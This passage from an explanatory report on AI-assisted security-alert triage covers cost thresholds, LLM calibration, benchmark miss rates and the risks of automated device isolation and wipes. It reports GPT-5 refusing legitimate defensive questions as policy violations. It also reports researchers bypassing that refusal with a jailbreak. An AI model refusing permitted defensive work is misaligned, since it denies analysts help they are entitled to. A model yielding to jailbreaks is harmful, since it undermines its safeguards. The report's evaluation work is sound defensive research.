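At a probability of 17%, the expected loss averted is about 17,000, which easily justifies isolating the laptop but not the server. Whether 17% is high enough therefore depends on the action. However, an attack on a critical server would probably cost more than one on a laptop. If isolating the server averted a loss of 400,000, it would be worth doing at any probability above 12.5%, so 17% would be enough.

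The table compares each action with doing nothing, but a SOC can also review the alert first and isolate the device only if the reviewer finds an attack. For the server, this is clearly better than doing nothing, even though isolating it immediately is not. For the laptop, review saves the cost of isolation in the five out of six cases with no attack, but it also gives an attacker more time. With these figures and a reviewer who is always right, isolating the laptop immediately is better if more than about 10% of the loss would occur during the review.

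The 0.05% threshold for review is so low that a person should read practically every alert from this rule, including those without any sign of Word. That would be right if an analyst were always free, but in a SOC with a long queue, reviewing one alert means leaving another unread and missing whatever the analyst would have found in it. The practical rule is then to review alerts from highest to lowest *p* × *L* until time runs out.

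Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use an equivalent rule. They divide the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. They tested this in a simulation on a public set of network records, treating each record as an alert. These are the results for one of their two statistical models, with a missed attack counted as 10 and a false alarm as 1:

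| Rule for escalating | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score is 50% or more | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Model's score is 70% or more | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Corrected score is 9% or more | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

Every row uses the same model. Escalating at 9% instead of 50% cuts the total cost by more than four-fifths but adds about 7,400 false alarms. Some of this reduction is built in, because the same costs were used to choose the threshold and to judge it. The last row changes both the threshold and the correction of the scores, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

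Chowdhury and Tanvir added a safety rule that escalates any alert with an uncertain score, which they define as one between 45% and 55%. The rule never changes a decision, because alerts that score above 9% are already escalated. Scores close to that threshold, such as 8% or 10%, deserve a second look instead.

### What happens when the inputs are wrong

The 17% depends on two invented figures, and a real SOC would know neither exactly. This table shows the probability of an attack for other values.

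| Share of the rule's alerts that are attacks | Word 5 times as common in attacks | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 51% | 84% |

Human review, at 50, is worthwhile in every cell of the table. Isolating the laptop, which has a threshold of 2%, is worthwhile in seven of the nine cells. It clearly falls short in the top-left cell, and the next cell, at 1.96%, is too close to call. Isolating the server is worthwhile only in the three cells at 50% or above, and only narrowly in two of them. The laptop decision is therefore fairly robust, but the server decision depends on figures for which the SOC may have little evidence.

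An error in the estimated loss matters just as much. At 17%, isolating the laptop is worthwhile if it would avert a loss of at least about 12,000, so the estimate of 100,000 could be eight times too high without changing the decision. Isolating the server is worthwhile only if it would avert a loss of at least about 300,000.

The share of alerts that are attacks is the easier of the two likelihood figures to improve, because the SOC can count the attacks among its own closed alerts. The count will be too low if analysts have wrongly dismissed attacks. It can also go out of date quickly, since a wave of malicious documents aimed at finance departments could raise the share from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 within a day. The figure for Word is harder to estimate, because a SOC that has seen only five attacks through this rule has only five cases to work from.

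### Can the assistant's own confidence serve as the probability?

A simpler method is to ask the assistant for a percentage and compare it with the threshold, but this works only if the assistant is calibrated. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) explains that a calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model falls short of this. Researchers group the answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.8.

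Studies of language models on security tasks have mostly found overconfidence. Siddiq and colleagues had three models write 36,000 pieces of code for 100 security-critical tasks, asked each model how likely its code was to be secure, and then tested the code by attacking it. Overconfidence was widespread, and calibration was worse when the code had to fit into a realistic project with many files. The models were better at estimating whether their code was secure than whether it worked. Two of the three, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are small and old, so current models may do better.

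*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) measured calibration on a task closer to triage, extracting details from reports about attackers. The calibration error was 0.13 for the method of attack, 0.25 for the name of the attacker's campaign and 0.28 for the software flaws involved. Showing the model a few worked examples, a standard way to improve answers, raised these errors to 0.19, 0.26 and 0.35. Further training on the task also worsened calibration for attack methods and campaign names, but improved it for software flaws. In a separate test, where the model had to generate information instead of extracting it, the error for software flaws reached 0.91 after further training.

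Research outside security gives similar warnings. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration. Confidence estimates from small models may be the least informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. An organisation that runs a small model on its own servers to keep its logs private should probably ignore such percentages. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two models to a compact set of internal components and improved calibration by adjusting them. This may eventually offer a remedy, but customers who rent a model over the internet cannot make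 such adjustments.

None of these studies measured confidence in verdicts on alerts, so a SOC has to test its own assistant. It can group past verdicts by stated confidence and check what share of each group was right. If only 30% of the alerts the assistant labeled as attacks with 90% confidence were real attacks, the SOC should read "90%" as 30%. The SOC needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

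*From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) distinguishes calibration from two other useful properties, which are consistency (giving the same answer on repeated runs) and usefulness for ranking. An assistant that gave every attack 90% and every harmless alert 80% would rank alerts perfectly, but its percentages would be useless for a cost threshold. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues built, one agent produces a promising signal for ranking by rating the strength of its objection to the proposed verdict from 0 to 1. The final agent overturned 31 verdicts, correctly in every case. The rating was at least 0.8 for all of these and at most 0.2 for all the others. However, every attack that the system missed was among the verdicts with low ratings, so a weak objection did not guarantee a correct verdict.

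"High confidence" is not a sufficient reason to dismiss an alert, even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated. If it assigns a 95% probability that the finance laptop's alert is a false positive, a 5% chance of an attack remains. With a potential loss of 100,000, the expected loss from dismissal is 5,000, while a review costs 50. Dismissal would be justified on these figures only if the probability of a false positive were above 99.95%. A SOC would have to re-investigate about 6,000 randomly chosen dismissals made at that level and find no attacks before it could be 95% confident that the true attack rate was below 0.05%. Workflows like Elastic's, which close alerts when an agent reports a false positive with high confidence, depend on how often that label is wrong.

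### Stating uncertainty to a non-specialist

The person who decides whether to disconnect the laptop may be a finance manager with no security background. "Medium severity, 17% confidence" doesn't help that person and could easily mislead them, because it might mean a 17% chance of an attack or low confidence in the assistant's verdict. A count such as "about 1 in 6 alerts like this one" is harder to misread because it shows which group of alerts the number refers to.

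The manager also needs to know how far off the number could be and whether that would change the decision. If the SOC has counted its alerts and trusts the 1 in 100 figure, the middle row of the sensitivity table gives a range from 5% to 50%. Isolation is worthwhile throughout that range, so the uncertainty is no reason to wait. For the server, the uncertainty would be a reason to wait, and the message should say that the SOC cannot tell whether isolation is worthwhile.

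It helps to explain why the number is uncertain, too. A probability of 17% after every check is complete is likely to stay near 17%. On the finance laptop, nobody has yet phoned j.marsh or asked about a security test, and one answer could move the estimate a long way. A message to the manager might read:

> Someone may have broken into a laptop in your department. About 1 in 6 alerts like this one turns out to be a real attack, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2. A real attack could cost us around 100,000, because the laptop holds suppliers' bank details and payroll records. We recommend disconnecting it from the network now, which would cost about 2,000 in lost work. That is worth doing even if the risk is only 1 in 20. We are checking whether this was an authorised security test. If it was, we will reconnect the laptop straight away. Do you know of any urgent work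 on it that we should consider first?

The closing question is about the cost of disconnecting the laptop, the one thing the manager knows better than the SOC. If someone is about to use the laptop to send the month's salaries, disconnecting it could cost far more than 2,000, which would raise the threshold for isolating it. At a cost of 20,000, the threshold would be 20%, so isolating the laptop at 17% would no longer be worthwhile.

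It is still unclear whether messages like this lead to better decisions. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing analysts a corrected probability, a plain uncertainty label and a recommended action. They designed a 40-participant trial to test this but left it for future work, so their evidence comes entirely from simulated analysts who always follow the rule.

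## How many attacks do AI triage systems miss?

An assistant can safely close alerts by itself only if it rarely dismisses an attack. Researchers have begun to measure how often assistants miss attacks, and their results range from none to more than nine in ten. The results depend heavily on the model, its instructions, and whether the test supplies the evidence or makes the model search for it. The most detailed measurements come from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues built.

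### How ALERT-BENCH works

Tsegai and colleagues used public logs of staged attacks on company networks, with the attackers' actions labeled. They replayed four days of these logs through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts as they would on live activity. They then sampled 1,247 of these alerts, of which 225 relate to an attack.

The system under test starts with only one alert. It can search Wazuh for other alerts from the same rule, device or period. It can also look up a user name or an internet address, count alerts and look for unusual spikes. It then has to dismiss or escalate the original alert.

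The researchers gave this job to GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and organised its work in five common ways.

| Method | How the model works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
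| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

Tsegai and colleagues give some of these counts, and the others follow from their totals and rates. The F1 scores range from 0.371 for Chain-of-Verification to 0.744 for Direct-Prompt, the simplest method. Direct-Prompt missed the fewest attacks and escalated the fewest harmless alerts. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, compared with about 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

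A SOC using any of these methods could still have caught the intrusion. All 225 attack alerts belong to one campaign, and even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, giving a person dozens of chances to notice the attacker. Most of the alerts came from early, noisy steps. The attacker set off 126 by guessing page addresses on a web server and 94 by scanning WordPress, a program for running websites, for weaknesses. Only two came from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

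### Why the five methods dismissed attacks

The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, but only 30.3% when at least one did. The figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across all five methods, the agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those, or 18%, were attacks. Attacks also make up 18% of the whole sample, so an empty search was practically no evidence that an alert was harmless.

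Longer searches did not fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something and only 11.9% after two empty results. Alerts that are hard to investigate might produce both empty searches and wrong dismissals, so these figures do not prove that empty searches caused the dismissals. But on the 120 attack alerts where both systems found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall mainly because it more often found no records.

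However, empty searches account for only about a third of the 602 wrong dismissals. In the other 391, the agent found records and still closed the alert.

Asking the model to review its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 right ones wrong. Its false escalations rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of the 95 changes, it had retrieved no new records and had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 right ones wrong. It erred in the other direction, reversing correct escalations, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

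The agents also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, even though a dismissal usually ends the inquiry. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Self-Refine, Self-Consistency and Chain-of-Verification showed the same pattern.

Different methods missed different attacks. At least one of the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have missed only 11.6% of the attack alerts, but it would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts and investigated every alert five times.

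### How AIDA investigates an alert

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design their own system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program. They share a ledger, a record that they can add to but not alter. An investigation runs as follows:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and asks for up to five searches, one at a time.
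2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search. It records in the ledger whether the search returned records, found nothing or failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary checks the proposal against the ledger without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a specific piece of evidence is missing.
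5. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection. It escalates only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It dismisses only if there is positive evidence of a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. If something important is missing, it can order another round, up to a maximum of three.

On the finance laptop, the Executor would record that the network search found nothing. The Adversary could then object that nobody had checked whether the laptop was sending network records, and the Judge could order that check.

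With GPT-4.1 and the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.958. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that were attack-related. An average investigation took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, roughly the same as Chain-of-Verification. AIDA ran more searches before dismissing an alert (4.79 on average) than before escalating one (2.27).

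### Which part of AIDA made the difference

The researchers removed one agent at a time and repeated the test on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which were attack-related. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

| Version | Who decides | Attacks missed (of 54) | False escalations (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIDA | Judge | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |
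| No Judge | Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| No Adversary | Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| Strategist alone | Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |

Removing the Judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895. The whole loss came from false escalations, which rose from one to nine, while missed attacks fell by one. The other differences in F1 were not statistically significant.

The main test supports the same conclusion. The Judge overturned 31 proposals in that test, all of them false escalations, so it never turned a dismissal into an escalation. The Strategist's own proposals therefore missed only seven attacks, and the improvement from 40.4% to 3.1% came before the Adversary or the Judge acted. Further rounds did not contribute either, because every GPT-4.1 investigation ended in the first round.

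The Strategist's instructions may explain much of this improvement. Tsegai and colleagues told the Strategist that a missed attack is far worse than a false escalation, that it should try other searches after an empty one, and that for scans and other reconnaissance the content of the alert "is often the only signal that exists". This advice fits the test very well, because scanning and reconnaissance produced 223 of the 225 attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days. They print those instructions but not the ones for the five rival methods, so it is hard to tell whether the rivals had similar advice. If the instructions explain most of the gain, a SOC could get most of it from a single well-instructed agent with less than a fifth of the tokens.

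The choice of model also matters a great deal. The researchers ran the full AIDA on the same 300 alerts with five models that anyone can download. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model running AIDA | Attacks missed (of 54) | False escalations (of 246) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
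| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

Qwen3.5, one of the two smallest models, matched GPT-4.1 exactly on both counts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is almost the same size, missed 91% of the attacks. A SOC therefore has to repeat the measurement whenever the model changes, as with calibration.

### A filter on two rules would have scored higher

The sample has a serious weakness, which is visible in the counts for each detection rule.

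| Rule | Attack-related | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection starting | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter with no language model that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have missed five attacks and escalated no harmless alerts. Its F1 score would have been 0.989, better than AIDA's 0.958.

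Tsegai and colleagues publish these counts and point out that the attack alerts are concentrated in two rules, but they do not report how such a filter would perform. The omission is understandable, because nobody could have written the filter without already knowing which alerts were attacks. On a real website, ordinary visitors cause web-server errors all the time, so the same filter would flood the SOC with false alarms.

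The weakness makes the five common methods look worse, since they dismissed many alerts that a crude rule would have caught. It also makes AIDA's 3.1% much less informative. Most triage is hard because the same rule matches both attacks and legitimate activity, as the rule for encoded PowerShell does, and this sample contains hardly any such cases. Only five attack alerts came from outside the two web-server rules. They appear to be the three alerts from scanning for network services and the two from gaining administrator rights, since the counts match. AIDA missed four of the five. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but they do not suggest that AIDA's success on web-server errors would carry over to harder alerts.

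AIDA also ran on a second scenario from the same collection of logs, in which the attacker broke into a web server, cracked passwords and stole data. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. The Strategist caused the one miss by searching for a web address that the attacker had tried only once. The search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss it. Neither the Adversary nor the Judge spotted the gap in the evidence, although an independent reviewer can. The researchers did not run the five rival methods on this scenario, so their comparison with AIDA is based on four days of logs.

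The same people designed the test and the system that performed best on it, and nobody else has repeated the comparison yet. They note that the logs lack change records and account roles, which analysts often need to judge whether an activity was legitimate. They present AIDA as support for analysts and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

### What happens when attacks are rare

Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH. In a working SOC the share is usually far lower. Yang and colleagues, for example, tied 1 in 10,000 alerts to successful attacks. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks and escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. The following table applies these measured error rates to 100,000 alerts with different shares of attacks.

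| Attack-related alerts | Caught | Missed | False escalations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,043 (as in the test) | 17,482 | 561 | 962 | 95% |
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 969 | 31 | 1,162 | 45% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 97 | 3 | 1,173 | 8% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 10 | 0 | 1,174 | 0.8% |

AIDA makes errors at the same rate in every row, so precision falls only because attacks become rarer while false escalations do not. At 1 attack in 1,000 alerts, 12 of every 13 escalations are false. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 12 false escalations, and chance alone would allow a precision anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

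A precision of 8% can still be useful, because analysts would read about 1,270 alerts instead of 100,000. At the invented costs used earlier, reviewing an alert is worthwhile even when the chance of an attack is far lower than 8%. The greater danger is that 12 false alarms for every real attack make analysts sceptical of the alerts, as may have happened at Target.

The real figure could easily be lower than 8%. Four rules produced 1,006 of the 1,022 harmless alerts in the test, most of them routine events such as successful mail logins. A SOC whose harmless alerts include administrators' scripts, security tests and unusual finance macros would probably see more false escalations.

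Tsegai and colleagues also report that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were harmless, but that share, unlike the false-negative rate, depends on how rare attacks are.

### SIABench: supplying the evidence

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on a different test, SIABench. Its triage part has 135 alerts from two network intrusion-detection programs, which the researchers ran on public recordings of harmless traffic and attack traffic. Each alert comes with a recording of about 10,000 packets of the network traffic around it. The model can run analysis tools on the recording and must classify the alert as a true or false positive.

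| Model | Attacks missed (of 55) | Harmless alerts called attacks (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (2%) | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 |

The main difference from ALERT-BENCH is probably that the model already has the evidence, so it may misread the recording but cannot fail to find it. GPT-4o-mini, a small model older than GPT-4.1, missed only 15% of attacks when given the recording, while GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% with the five common methods when it had to search. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate was low partly because it readily labeled alerts as attacks, including 34 of the 80 harmless ones.

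The attacks in SIABench may also be easier to recognise. Many are conspicuous, such as floods of traffic meant to knock a server offline or repeated password guessing. Real networks mix harmless and malicious traffic, but one of the two collections, which supplied 100 of the 135 alerts, stores them in separate files. A model can therefore often answer correctly by judging whether the whole file looks like an attack, without working out what caused the particular alert.

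GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are newer than GPT-4.1, which must explain some of the gap. Neither group ran the other's test, so the size of this effect is unknown. Giving GPT-4.1 the relevant records for each ALERT-BENCH alert would show how many of its mistakes came from poor searching.

GPT-5 classified every harmless alert correctly, but the test included only 80 of them. A system that wrongly escalates 3.7% of harmless alerts would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 80 right. At that error rate, with 1 attack in 1,000 alerts, precision would be below 3%. GPT-5 also rejected some of the researchers' questions as violations of its usage policy, although they concerned defence. Jajodia and colleagues got round this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's restrictions. A SOC should not depend on jailbreaks, and a person still needs to examine any alert that the model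 refuses.

The same models did less well at full investigations. The other part of SIABench has 25 incidents with 229 questions about what the attacker did, and it covers memory dumps, malicious files and phishing emails as well as network traffic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident, but it got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 did so in 5. A common cause was that a wrong answer early in an investigation led to wrong answers later. For instance, a model that cannot extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic cannot answer any questions about the PDF's contents.

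### Tests of related skills

Two other tests measure skills that triage needs, though not triage itself. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can find a specific fact in a large set of logs. The researchers staged eight attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems and collected 57 tables of logs. The agent starts from one alert and searches the tables to answer a question about another part of the same attack. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer earns part of a point if it contains some of the intermediate findings.

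Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score on the 589 questions in ExCyTIn-Bench, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338. One of the eight attacks, in which a document's macro installs a hidden PowerShell program, resembles the suspected attack on the finance laptop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.754 on that attack and GPT-4.1 scored 0.315. Since the five common methods in ALERT-BENCH all ran on GPT-4.1, a newer model would probably miss fewer than 40% of the attacks there. But every question in ExCyTIn-Bench assumes that an attack took place, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would mistake harmless activity for an attack or dismiss a real one.

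*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested how well models understand security material. It used multiple-choice questions and gave credit only when a model picked every correct option and no wrong one. In scores from November 2025, models correctly answered 23 to 34% of the questions about malware behaviour and 43 to 53% of those about threat reports that they read as page images. Models that reason at length before answering did not gain as much as they do in mathematics or programming.

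None of these groups tested a leading commercial model from the second half of 2026. Current assistants may well miss fewer attacks than the published figures suggest, but a SOC would need a new test to know.

### What accuracy claims leave out

Direct-Prompt classified 1,155 of the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH correctly, an accuracy of 93%, but missed 40% of the attacks. Zhao and colleagues report 93.7% accuracy at identifying threats, which cannot be converted into a false-negative rate. An F1 score alone does not determine the false-negative rate either, as the wide range of possible recall for CORTEX showed.

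Elastic's 92% measures agreement with analysts, so it goes up even when the agents and the analyst both dismiss an attack.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes an experiment in which a triage agent achieved perfect precision and recall, while a set of fixed rules missed one attack. The experiment used six invented alerts, four of which were attacks. A perfect score on so few attacks is weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because a system that misses half of all attacks would still catch all four about once in every 16 attempts.

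A buyer can ask a vendor for the information that a single percentage omits:

- How many attack-related alerts did the test include, and how many of them did the system dismiss?
- How many harmless alerts did it include, and how many did the system escalate?
- Who decided which alerts were attacks, and did they see the system's verdict first?
- How well would a simple filter on the detection rules have done?
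- Did the vendor count alerts that the system refused or failed to finish?
- Which model did the vendor test, and do customers get the same one?

Results from live customers need particular care because nobody knows how many attacks were missed unless someone re-examines a sample of the dismissed alerts. Even in a controlled test, a vendor's system would have to catch about 300 independent attacks without a miss for the vendor to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. The 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH would not meet that standard even if AIDA had caught them all, because they came from one attacker over four days, so they are not independent.

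## What can go wrong when a response is automated?

The message to the finance manager recommends disconnecting the laptop. If the SOC has connected the assistant to the EDR product and the device management system, the assistant could do that itself within seconds, without asking anyone. It could also choose other responses, from copying a few records to erasing the laptop.

### The responses available on a managed device

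Most details in this table come from Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, which documents its EDR product, and from Microsoft's list of Intune remote actions. Other vendors offer similar actions with different limits.

| Response | What it does | What it interrupts | How to undo it | Reach of one command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Copies lists of running programs, connections and logs | Almost nothing | Nothing to undo | One device, or every device that a log query finds |
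| Stop a process | Ends a running program | Unsaved work in that program | Start it again, without the unsaved work | Usually one device |
| Quarantine a file | Stops a file from running and locks it away | Any program that needs the file | Release the file | One device, or every device that has the file |
| Isolate the device | Cuts all network access except to the security service | Email, shared folders, online applications | Release the device from the console | One device, or every device that a log query finds |
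| Disable the account | Blocks the user's logins | The user's work on every device | Enable the account again | One account, wherever the user needs it |
| Lock the device | Locks the screen | Use of the device until someone unlocks it | Enter the passcode | Usually one device |
| Push a script or policy | Runs commands or changes settings | Whatever the change breaks | Push a second change, if the device can still receive it | Every device in the chosen group |
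| Wipe the device | Resets it to factory settings | All work on the device | Impossible, except by restoring a backup | Up to 100 devices in Intune's console |

Not every response exists on every device. Intune's actions for Windows laptops, for example, do not include a lock.

An administrator can usually end isolation with one click, because the device keeps its link to the security service. But Microsoft warns that devices behind a web proxy might not recover from full isolation. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company's network, loses contact with the security service once isolation starts. Somebody may then have to run a release script on the laptop itself. Each script works on only one device and expires after three days.

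Isolation can also have unintended effects. Isolating a server that runs virtual machines under Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off all of those virtual machines. If a device is offline, the EDR product keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days. If j.marsh closed the laptop on Tuesday afternoon and reopened it on Thursday, it could lose its connection then, even if the SOC had already found the alert harmless.

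Milder automated responses also have side effects. Selective isolation can keep Outlook and Teams working, but only the classic versions. Microsoft's EDR product can also leave the device's network connection on and block every program that lacks a Microsoft-issued signature, which would probably stop the accounting software on a finance laptop.

A wipe is the only response in the table that nobody can reverse. Microsoft says that by default it deletes all user data, settings and management policies from a Windows device. One option continues the wipe even if the device loses power, and it can leave some devices unable to start. A pending wipe also overrides most other pending commands, so an administrator cannot save a device by sending it a restart or a scan. Intune's standard Help Desk Operator role includes permission to wipe, so a junior employee's account may be enough to erase a device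 unless the organisation requires a second administrator to approve the command.

### How fast intruders move

The argument for letting software act alone is that people are often too slow. CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software, measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first device to another. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that financially motivated criminals averaged 29 minutes in 2025, which it calls a 65% increase in speed over 2024. That implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, data began leaving the victim's network within four minutes of the first access.

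A threat-hunting report from CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group specialised in stealing from online services, so isolating a laptop might not have helped.

CrowdStrike profits when customers worry about speed, and its data comes from its own investigations. An average breakout time also leaves out intruders who never reached a second device. Even so, an average of 29 minutes would be a serious problem for a SOC that takes hours to get to an alert.

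The invented figures for the finance laptop (a 17% chance of an attack, an avoidable loss of 100,000 and an isolation cost of 2,000) allow a rough estimate of the cost of waiting. The estimate assumes that an intruder is equally likely to move on in any minute, with an average of 29 minutes, and that the whole loss occurs at that moment. After *t* minutes, the share of intruders who have moved on is 1 − e^(−*t*/29). If a person reviews the alert first and isolates the laptop only after finding an attack, the expected cost is 17% × (2,000 + that share × 100,000). The table omits the cost of the review because it is the same either way.

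| Time until the reviewer decides | Intruders who have moved on | Expected cost of reviewing first | Cost of isolating at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 900 | 2,000 |
| 3 minutes | 10% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 minutes | 29% | 5,300 | 2,000 |
| 30 minutes | 64% | 11,300 | 2,000 |
| 4 hours | Almost 100% | 17,300 | 2,000 |

On these assumptions, the reviewer has about three minutes before waiting becomes worse than isolating the laptop. Elastic's analysts used to take 30 minutes to complete an investigation, while its agents take less than 3. An assistant could therefore complete an investigation that short before isolating the laptop, but it would not have time to wait for a person to repeat the work.

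The calculation probably overstates the harm from waiting, because an intruder who reaches a second device has not yet done all the damage. The reviewer has about a tenth of the average breakout time, so if intruders took five hours on average to break out, the reviewer would have half an hour.

### Automatic containment in practice

Microsoft sells automatic containment as "attack disruption". Microsoft says it can isolate a device when its analysis of related alerts indicates "with high confidence" that an attacker is using the device as an active foothold. The finance laptop has one alert and an estimated 17% chance of an attack, so it would probably not qualify. Microsoft still labels automatic isolation a preview feature. It isolates only devices involved in the incident, for a limited time, and an operator can end the isolation early.

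The software can also disable an account, or contain it by making protected devices refuse certain kinds of connection from it. On critical servers, it blocks only particular ports and directions of traffic so that the servers can keep working. Microsoft lets administrators exclude accounts from automatic action. Excluding an account that runs an essential service prevents an automatic response from interrupting that service, but the software also will not act automatically against the account if an intruder steals it.

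One published success resembles the finance laptop. Microsoft reported that its software disrupted a ransomware attack on the direct-selling company QNET in 128 seconds (CyberExperts, 2026). The second stage of the attack never arrived, and the intruder did not move to other devices. The attack techniques CyberExperts lists include a user opening a malicious file. CyberExperts also notes that containing a stolen account does not stop a program already running on a laptop, which is why Microsoft added automatic isolation for workstations.

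Another case shows that the first automatic response may not be enough. In an attack described by Microsoft (2026), the software blocked some of the stolen accounts, but the intruder held other administrator accounts. The intruder used these to change Group Policy, the Windows system for sending settings to many computers at once, first to switch off Microsoft's security software and then to distribute ransomware. In a second round, the software disrupted more than a dozen compromised accounts and devices and temporarily blocked new Group Policy settings, which stopped the attack. A SOC that treated the first round as the end of the incident would have stopped investigating too early.

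Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack* reports that Microsoft's software contained 120,000 compromised accounts and protected more than 180,000 devices in six months. Microsoft counted these successes itself. A buyer would also need to know how many healthy devices and innocent users the software cut off, and how long it took to reconnect them.

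Automatic containment also changes the systems the SOC monitors. When Microsoft's software contains a user on a domain controller, one of the servers that manage everybody's accounts, it edits a Group Policy setting, and the change spreads to the other domain controllers. Microsoft warns that this may raise an alert. An assistant that has no information about the containment could misclassify the change as an attack like the one just described.

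### The wipes at Stryker

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment with 56,000 employees, suffered a destructive attack on 11 March 2026. People, not an AI, ordered the devices wiped, but the case shows what attackers can do with the authority of a management console. The company, the press and the attackers gave different accounts of the attack.

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Stryker | An attack on its internal Microsoft systems disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping |
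| Unnamed sources in the press | Intruders used Intune to wipe almost 80,000 devices within hours |
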